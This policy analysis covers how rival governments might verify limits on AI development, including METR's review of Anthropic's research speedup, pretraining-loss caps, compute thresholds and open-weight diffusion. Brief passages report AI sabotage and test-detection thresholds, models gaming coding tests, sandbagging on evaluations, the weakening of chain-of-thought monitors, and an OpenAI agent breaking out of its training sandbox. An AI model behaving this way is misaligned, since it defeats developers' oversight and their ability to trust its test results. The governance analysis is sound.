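METR, where Cotra works, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. From August to October 2026, a small METR team investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Few outsiders have seen as much of a leading AI company's research as this team did. Over eleven weeks, it examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team took no payment from Anthropic.

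METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

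METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. It understood that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but researchers at Anthropic described signs that it might soon do so.

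These results are a poor basis for deciding who has crossed a line. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and 2 lies inside METR's confidence interval, so the evaluators couldn't establish from the main index whether progress was above or below the threshold, even with extensive access and a cooperative company. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, while much of research is deciding which question to ask.

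METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the material the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't weigh that evidence for themselves. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security thus appeared even with an evaluator that Anthropic had invited. A Chinese inspector would have received less information, and China would have had the same worry about an American inspector.

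### A threshold met in advance

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than double. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below double, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might be more than double. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

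In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, argued on 6 November that it already had. Four days later Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

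A rule that counts expected progress helps safety because a company can strengthen its safeguards before the dangerous model exists, but it suits a treaty less well. An inspector can compare a test result with a limit, whereas a forecast depends on the judgement of people whose government may want a particular answer. A state could stay below the line by forecasting slow progress at its own laboratories, and its rival could accuse it of a breach that hadn't happened yet.

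Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. It plans stronger security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks on how its models behave, and risk reports with outside review. It has promised to delay development if it needs time to show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. So several companies with similar abilities could each cross the threshold and continue development.

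A treaty could turn the threshold into a ban, but states would be strongly tempted to cheat. In the earlier example, A = 10 and D = 4, so if a limit on automated research covered 90% of both the advantage and the danger, a state that secretly broke it would gain 9 and suffer an expected loss of 3.6. The only ways to change this are to make cheating easy to detect or to persuade governments that the danger is much greater. Proposed legal limits on the pace of automated research would create the same temptation.

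### What a test can miss

Capability tests produce results late in development. OpenAI could establish what Astra might be able to do only after training a version worth testing, and by then its researchers had been working with the model. This still leaves time before a product is released, but an agreement meant to prevent loss of control has to consider that the dangerous period may begin inside the laboratory. A state that trained a forbidden model would also already have it when the result arrived, and no inspector could be sure that it had deleted every copy. Developers can shorten the delay by testing unfinished versions at intervals, and they can track pretraining loss throughout the main run.

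The result also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's ability. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts to break into a system. A tester who runs it once will probably report a failure, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). Better software around the model, longer reasoning or a little extra training can change the result further. A failed test therefore shows only that the testers didn't find the ability with the methods and resources they used.

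Unlike companies that want safe products, states that want to stay below a capability limit have a reason to avoid thorough testing. They could give their testers poor tools, or train the model to do badly on the agreed tasks and undo that training afterwards. As models improve, they may also become able to detect tests and behave differently during them. Anthropic's policy allows for this possibility, and for AI systems doing much of the research behind the company's own safety assessments.

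Even good tests become less useful as models improve. A capture-the-flag exercise on which scores rise from 27% to 76% in three months will soon no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Testers can write harder problems, but a problem that would take an expert several weeks to solve takes a lot of work to write and check. Testers also can't safely try out the full threat, so they rely increasingly on expert opinion to judge the highest levels of capability. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra reflects this difficulty.

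That uncertainty is a sensible reason for a company to add safeguards, but under a treaty the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers must prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, they may be unable to clear many of the strongest commercial models. If inspectors must prove that a model has the ability, some dangerous models will pass. Either way, the test results would show a rival what the model could do for an army, which is also a drawback of foreign tests of models above a compute threshold.

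### Abilities that states might give up

States could most easily restrict AI's ability to help amateurs make known biological and chemical weapons. Governments have their own experts, so they gain almost nothing from a public chatbot that can coach a science graduate, while an engineered disease could reach any country. Suppose a rule against this covers 5% of the advantage in the earlier example and 20% of the danger. A state that broke it would gain 0.5 and lose 0.8, so it would do better to comply. The underlying knowledge is also used in medicine, so the rule would have to require filters and protection against theft rather than restrict training. The rule would reduce the risk from terrorists but would not address loss of control.

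New biological weapons are a harder case. A state with a weapons programme might value a model that could replace scarce specialists, even though the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids such weapons. The convention has no verification system, so if a rival built such a model and said it was for vaccine research, a government would have to decide whether to believe that claim.

For loss of control, the most promising ability to draw the line at is sabotage. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could secretly undermine the company's work, for example by tampering with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. No government wants its own laboratories sabotaged, but an intelligence service would like to use a model's skill at deceiving its engineers and concealing what it has done against somebody else. Banning the ability would therefore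 still take away something of military value.

No state has reason to want a model inclined to use those skills against its owner. A government would give up very little by limiting that inclination, but the limit would require tests of how a model behaves when it has no sign that it is being watched, and those are less developed than tests of what it can do. China and the United States could work on such tests together. Each could run them on its own models and keep the results secret. This would make both countries safer, though neither could check the other's claims.

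## Drawing the line by pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Developers can measure it during the main training run, long before the model is ready for capability tests. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that rival companies use it to set limits they would all promise not to cross. Loss has some advantages over training compute, but it covers only the first stage of training, and each company so far computes its score on its own private code.

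### How the score works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Raschka (2026), *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the model is given "I really like" and puts some probability on the correct next word, "chocolate". To get the loss, a tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token, drops the minus sign, and averages the results over the text. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, the terms would be 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss would be 0.84.

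Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.90 is a perplexity of about 2.46, and a loss of 0.76 is about 2.14. A model with a perplexity of 2.46 is about as unsure as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and the model with the lower loss could store the same text in about 16% less space. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes from this compression, and that most other techniques only harness it.

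A model has the same pretraining loss whether a hospital or a defence ministry uses it, so loss can't separate civilian from military work. But a line based on loss applies to everyone in the same way, and two governments could discuss a number without first deciding what counts as a weapon.

Loss is also a more direct proxy for danger than training compute is. Heim and Koessler relied on compute partly because it correlates with better text prediction, which loss measures directly. Better data or a more efficient method lowers the loss without raising compute, so a loss limit would catch many of the small, well-trained models that fall below a compute threshold. It would also exclude an enormous weather model, which can't predict text. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought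 it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

The limit would miss dangerous systems that aren't language models. A model trained on viral genomes also has a loss, but it isn't comparable to a loss on computer code because the data are of different kinds.

### What the limit would stop

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss scores with the proposal. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. As the scores fell, the models became fluent in conversation, then expert at cybersecurity, and most recently able to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

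Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not go past the first limit until a concrete milestone showed that people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI, and then they could continue to the next. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Chain-of-thought monitors look for signs of trouble in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and Pachocki expects them to work less well as models improve.

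Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave the idea a broader purpose in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. They argued that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid being left behind. After one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its isolated training environment in September, the company paused work on its strongest models, which Altman and Brockman said had set it back against its competitors.

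They suggested perplexity as the measure and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". But loss has no human reference point. A model may be much better than an excellent programmer at guessing the next token in a colleague's code and still be a worse programmer. The score can rank models, but establishing how far a given score is above human ability would require other tests.

Neither essay sets the first limit, so there is no rule yet that a developer could break. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an obvious candidate, but Pachocki offers it as a forecast. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their essay a fancy way of saying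 there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a promise to stop until monitoring improves would mean something if the companies agreed on a number.

Governments are largely missing too. Pachocki wants an industry standard. Altman connected it to the White House Accord, under which AI companies had agreed to develop safety standards, but that doesn't make a loss limit a commitment between states. Altman and Brockman also write that countries have a growing security interest in the most capable systems, which gives governments good reason to be wary of a limit.

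### How soon a limit would matter

Two days after OpenAI published its figures, METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper covers 13 models that OpenAI had scored on the same set of code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. METR fitted two straight lines to the scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

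The two rates imply very different deadlines for negotiators. If the best model has a loss of 0.76 and the limit is 0.70, developers would reach the limit in about two years and nine months at the earlier rate, but in less than five months at the later rate.

The later rate comes from less than a year of releases, and it may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation than a lasting acceleration: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, part of the steep fall was catching up, and progress should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

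The measurement might also exaggerate the break. Toby Ord, who studied how inference compute undermines training thresholds, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right, but broader capability indices don't show the same break. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that differences in how well models use a long answer might explain this, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss depends on one token at a time, while most capability tests let a model write many.

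### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

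The first is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which METR had used to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
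| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 22 points apart. Epoch AI, the research group whose index Anthropic adapted, estimates that frontier models usually gain 16.6 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, the 22-point difference is more than a year of progress. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly equal loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

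A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan made this point himself. The capability index is Anthropic's own, but OpenAI's graph supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have permitted nearly all the progress OpenAI's reasoning models made in those years.

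Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could worsen a model's score without weakening the model. For example, the model could be built to always give a tenth of its probability to a nonsense token. Every correct token would then get 90% of the probability it would otherwise have had, which adds 0.105 to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would score about 0.80, and ordinary software could discard the nonsense token before a user saw it. At METR's later rate, this trick would hide about eight months of progress.

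An inspector who could examine the model would catch something that crude. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry more about changes with an innocent explanation. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or change how it divides text into tokens, and either could raise the score. Auditors would have to read the training code and perhaps retrain the model a little to see whether the company had hidden some of the model's ability. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most of the alternatives, unless someone sabotages it on purpose, which a treaty between rivals has to allow for.

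The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, while reinforcement learning teaches it to do whatever earns a reward, so a model that can pass a coding test by tampering with it may learn to do that. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and according to 凤凰网 it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A loss limit could slow the growth of general ability while making models more likely to act against their developers' wishes.

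Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would have to follow any limit OpenAI proposed, so its objections aren't disinterested. But according to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki had already named four difficulties himself: comparing companies, connecting a score to specific dangers, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go.

Connecting the score to specific dangers may be the hardest of these for negotiators. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A government asked to give up everything below 0.70 would want to know what it was giving up and what danger it was avoiding, and nobody could answer either question.

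### How much progress would continue

Kaplan's comparisons show that models can improve while their loss stays the same, but not how much this would weaken a limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated it from 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each model's base version, meaning the model as it was before later training, and fitted a straight-line relationship:

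capability score = a − b × loss + c × release date

In the last term, c is the number of points by which a model should outscore one with the same loss released a year earlier. Ivanov's estimate was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Overall, the best open-weight reasoning models had improved by 13.3 points a year. The estimate for c is 52% of that rate, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

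If the same relationship held under a limit on loss, models would gain 13.8 points in two years, about what they would otherwise gain in one. Ivanov says a limit could at most slow progress by about half, but that this might still be worth having.

The relationship might well not hold under a limit. The developers in the sample were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would move money and researchers to everything else, so progress at fixed loss would probably speed up. But some open-weight developers may also have trained on the outputs of stronger closed models. In that case, part of the 6.9 points came from better pretraining at other companies, which a limit would stop. These effects work in opposite directions, and a sample of 19 models is too small to show which is larger. Ivanov got noticeably different figures when he looked at models from a single developer, although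 52% stayed within the error margins. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

Larsen and colleagues consider the more worrying possibility that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human. That AI could then find ways to build smarter systems without crossing the limit. They still favour the proposal because they think progress is dangerously fast and a first standard could be improved later.

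A limit that stops half of future progress isn't very attractive to a government deciding whether to cheat. If advantage and danger both grow with capability, the limit prevents about half of each. In the earlier example, with A = 10 and D = 4, a lone cheat would then gain 5 and lose 2. If reinforcement learning produces a larger share of the danger than of the advantage, as Kaplan fears, the limit prevents less of D and the temptation to cheat grows.

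### A score that two governments could share

A loss of 0.80 at one company currently can't be compared with a loss at another. Each company measures its models on its own code, and according to oaoage, Kaplan says that outsiders can compare only how steeply the loss curves fall. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI.

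Suppose two models predict the same thousand words equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. One splits the text into 1,300 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.90. The other splits it into 1,800 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.65. A limit of 0.70 per token would forbid the second model and permit the first. The difference in tokenization would also distort the slopes, since the same improvement would look 28% smaller on the second model's scale.

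Testers can easily fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. OpenAI employees quickly said that this kind of adjustment isn't hard, and Ivanov made one for his 19 models.

The private code is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI has a sensible reason for using it, since a model predicts text it saw in training unusually well and so appears better than it is. But a foreign government can't rerun the test or find out whether the code is typical. Under a limit, a developer could choose messier code to get a worse score. So rival governments couldn't base a ban on scores that each developer computes for itself.

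They could use a common text instead. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could assemble one fairly easily, and Ivanov's results support this view, since his main estimate barely changed when he measured loss on web pages instead of code. Negotiators would have to agree on a balance of English, Chinese and programming languages, because models do better in the languages they were trained on most. They would also need new text for each test, or a developer could train its next model to do badly on the old one. Ivanov used only material published after the models' training data ended, and governments could do the same, for example with code published in the week before a test.

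If every model were scored on the same text, anyone could check the score of a model whose base version can be downloaded. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the strongest American ones are closed, so American officials could check more Chinese scores than Chinese officials could check American ones. Neither side could be sure that the other had no better unreleased model.

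A shared score would at least reveal less than a foreign capability test. A rival would learn roughly how advanced a model was, but not whether it could plan an air campaign or break into a power company. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security but not remove it. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its figures because competitors could see from them where it stood, and an intelligence agency would be just as interested in whether its country was ahead.

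The leader would have another reason to refuse. When it reached the limit it would have to stop, while a rival with a higher loss could continue until it drew level. Bessent had said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and this rule would erase that lead. The country behind would want the limit to stay in place until it had caught up, while the leader would want the monitoring milestone declared met as early as possible. If the milestone was a new monitoring tool built by an American company, the two governments would also have to decide whether Chinese developers could go past the limit without it or the company had to give it to them.

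Larsen and colleagues warn that while both governments waited, developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit prevented them from using. Spies could steal those methods. A state that left the agreement could apply them all in its next training run, and a rival would not see the new score until the model already existed.

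## How the line moves as capabilities spread

A limit can stop working even if everybody obeys it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can eventually stay below a fixed compute limit. The most capable models also keep improving, so a limit that applies only to them moves up and leaves older dangerous models unrestricted. How fast these two changes happen determines how soon negotiators would have to revise an agreement and how many countries it would eventually have to cover.

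### How long a fixed compute limit lasts

Suppose a dangerous ability takes C operations of training today and the limit is T. If better methods divide the requirement by g each year, the ability takes C/g^t operations after t years. It slips under the limit when C/g^t falls to T, which happens after:

t = ln(C/T) ÷ ln(g) years

Suppose training a dangerous model now takes 10^27 operations, the legal limit is 10^26, and the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. The requirement must fall tenfold to reach the limit, which takes ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.30 ÷ 1.10, or about 2.1 years. After that, a developer can build the model legally.

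Nobody knows the exact value of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given performance falls each year. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites estimates from 2 to 6. The limit would last 3.3 years if g is 2 and about 15 months if g is 6. The geometric mean of 2 and 6 is about 3.5, which gives 22 months.

Those estimates are from 2025 or earlier, and METR has since found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, methods became 27 times as efficient in a year. At that rate the limit would last only eight months, though it would last longer against developers who didn't have Anthropic's methods.

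The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has already become a weaker guide to capability. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more compute than that, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). DeepSeek's V3 took about a third of the threshold. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the March 2025 version of V3 scores 136.5 and the original GPT-4 scores 125.8. The error ranges overlap slightly, but V3 is very probably the better model.

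A lower limit lasts longer. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold each year (g = 3), each tenfold reduction in the limit T adds 2.1 years. Under MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 operations, developers would need 6.3 years to reach an ability that takes 10^27 today. But the cap would also immediately ban many harmless models. Governments could start with a higher limit and divide it by g every year, but they would then forbid some harmless models merely because other developers had learned to do more with the same compute.

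The formula counts only operations, but developers also care about price. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power of AI chips per dollar has doubled about every two years. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $700 million. After 2.1 years with g = 3, the same ability would take a tenth of the operations, which would cost about $34 million on the cheaper hardware. So by the time the model became legal, far more companies and governments could afford to train it.

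### A limit tied to the frontier

A regulator could avoid a fixed threshold by covering only the most advanced models of the day. Hooker's yearly adjustment and the proposal to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models both work roughly like this. This keeps the number of covered models manageable, but the threshold rises while the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls.

Suppose a rule covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one. The largest run today takes 10^27 operations, so the limit is 10^26. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows by a factor, h, of 4 to 5 a year. The limit then fails after ln(C/T) ÷ ln(g × h) years. With g = 3 and h = 4.5, it fails in less than 11 months, compared with 2.1 years for the fixed limit. After two years the limit is 2 × 10^27 operations, but training a model with the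 dangerous ability takes only 1.1 × 10^26.

Whether this matters depends on the danger. An old hacking model may become less threatening as defenders get better models and fix the flaws it can find. A model that can help design a new disease doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one. An agreement on that danger, or on loss of control, therefore needs a limit tied to the ability itself.

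### Leaders and followers

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance over time, so the biggest spenders can do things nobody could do before. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to training data.

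Image recognition shows how strong the access effect can be. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The improvements that lowered this cost also helped researchers with large budgets build more accurate programs.

Suppose an ability costs $700 million to develop today, and its cost falls by a factor of 4.2 a year because better methods cut it by a factor of 3 and cheaper hardware by a factor of 1.4. A company with $50 million to spend can afford to develop it after about 22 months, and a laboratory with $1 million can after about four and a half years. By the time the company with $50 million can afford it, the original developer's $700 million buys the equivalent of 14 times as much training as it did at the start.

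The leading developers will usually encounter a dangerous ability first, so a government that watches a few large developers can learn about it early. Pilz and colleagues think such oversight can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Other developers then reach the same ability one after another. Even if a leading developer shelves a model it finds it can't control, the cost of building a similar one keeps falling until somebody less careful can afford it.

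Followers catch up faster when performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues mean tasks such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and had little left to gain. A treaty limit would create an artificial ceiling, where the leaders would stop while everyone else kept approaching it.

An agreement between two states could then break down because of a third. In the earlier example, with A = 10 and D = 4, two states each got 0 if both refrained and −8 if both built. Suppose a third state hasn't signed and builds anyway. If the two members keep refraining, each gets −14, because it falls behind the outsider and faces the danger the outsider creates. If they both build too, the advantages cancel and the danger from three builders leaves each with −12, so both would rather give up the agreement than keep it.

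The United States and China have some time before this happens, because few other countries have enough chips. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But the amount added worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If other countries keep their 18% share of the additions, within two years they will be adding as much each quarter as the whole world does now.

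### How far open models trail closed ones

If a developer publishes a strong model's parameters, followers don't have to train their own. A laboratory with $1 million can download the model the day it is released and needs only the hardware to run it. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is therefore a useful measure of how quickly abilities spread.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap widens by a day for every day without a better open model, so Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November. Other major open-weight models since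 2024 were 71 to 130 days behind at launch.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the average gap between open-weight models and the best models as about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI also found that the best capability score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. At the faster pace, a four-month gap represents almost twice as much progress as it did before, so a roughly stable gap in time doesn't mean that open-weight models are catching up in ability.

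The gap in cyber ability is somewhat longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the best open-weight model of October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The institute used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models did relatively worse on the long attacks.

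Open-weight models did better later in the year. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi's parameters were published about five months after Mythos 5. Neither model completed the hardest network.

These figures probably understate the leaders' advantage, for two reasons. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a score earlier with private models. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions outsiders can't see.

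Even so, a gap of several months is much shorter than the 22 months in the example of leaders and followers. The strongest followers have large budgets, and some companies give their models away. Smaller users benefit soon afterwards. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but they can't realistically find everyone with a gaming computer.

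### Copying a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model learns from the first model's successes without repeating the training that made them possible.

Distillation can weaken a compute limit a great deal. Suppose a company has a model with 30 billion parameters and trains it on 10 billion tokens of answers from a stronger model. The formula from the section on compute gives 1.8 × 10^21 operations for this training, less than 1/50,000 of a 10^26 limit. The company also had to train its original model, but the operations used to train the stronger model don't count toward the company's total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that no existing regime has an independent way to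 check whether developers have used distillation to get around a threshold.

*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Distillation isn't itself illegal, and many developers use it on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing systems.

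Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

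The second account seems more likely given the dates, at least for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi came out in October, at most two months after the closed model whose score it matched. Moonshot couldn't distil that model before it could use it, so it had little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. It could have distilled earlier American models, but its own work probably accounted for much of the rest of Kimi's performance.

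The disagreement matters for an agreement because the two explanations call for different remedies. If distillation is the main cause, American companies could slow the spread on their own by watching for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions or by keeping their strongest models in-house. If Chinese developers can mostly manage without distillation, those measures would cause little delay, and only a limit that China also accepted would work.

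### American export limits on supercomputers

In the 1990s the United States had to keep moving its export limit on high-performance computers, another dual-use technology. Weapons designers used them to simulate nuclear explosions, while universities and oil companies used similar machines for research. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and restricted exports of the fastest ones.

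In 1994 the US government raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. Separate limits for different groups of countries took effect in January 1996. The limits Kot described for China applied to a group that also included Russia, and sellers needed a licence for any faster computer. The dates given for later limits are when the White House announced them.

| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Main reason for the rise |
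|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Officials expected such machines to be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Ordinary business computers had become faster |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Processors continued to improve |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | The same, and the government dropped the separate military limit |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Buyers could link ordinary machines into powerful clusters |
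| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Officials expected such machines to be widely available soon |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, or about 73% a year. The first limit lasted three and a half years, but none of the next four lasted more than a year. As chips improved for commercial reasons, officials raised the limit in response.

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) provided much of the reasoning for the 1996 limits. It argued that a limit is defensible only while important military uses require computers more powerful than any that a government can no longer control. Whether a government could control a computer depended on factors such as its size, its price, how many had been sold and whether buyers needed the seller's help to run it. A government could track a few room-sized machines but had little hope of tracking thousands of small ones sold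 through dealers.

In 1995, researchers judged that computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) could no longer be controlled, and that the same would be true of 7,000-MTOPS computers by 1997. Many of the military applications they studied ran on machines of about 7,000 MTOPS or on machines of 10,000 and above. A control limit of 7,000 therefore still covered the most demanding applications, but not those just below the limit.

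Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) that the study had little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and hadn't assessed what countries such as China could do with them. By then a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained American computers without a licence. Congress responded by requiring exporters to give notice before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to this group of countries. It also required presidents to report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security before raising the notification level again.

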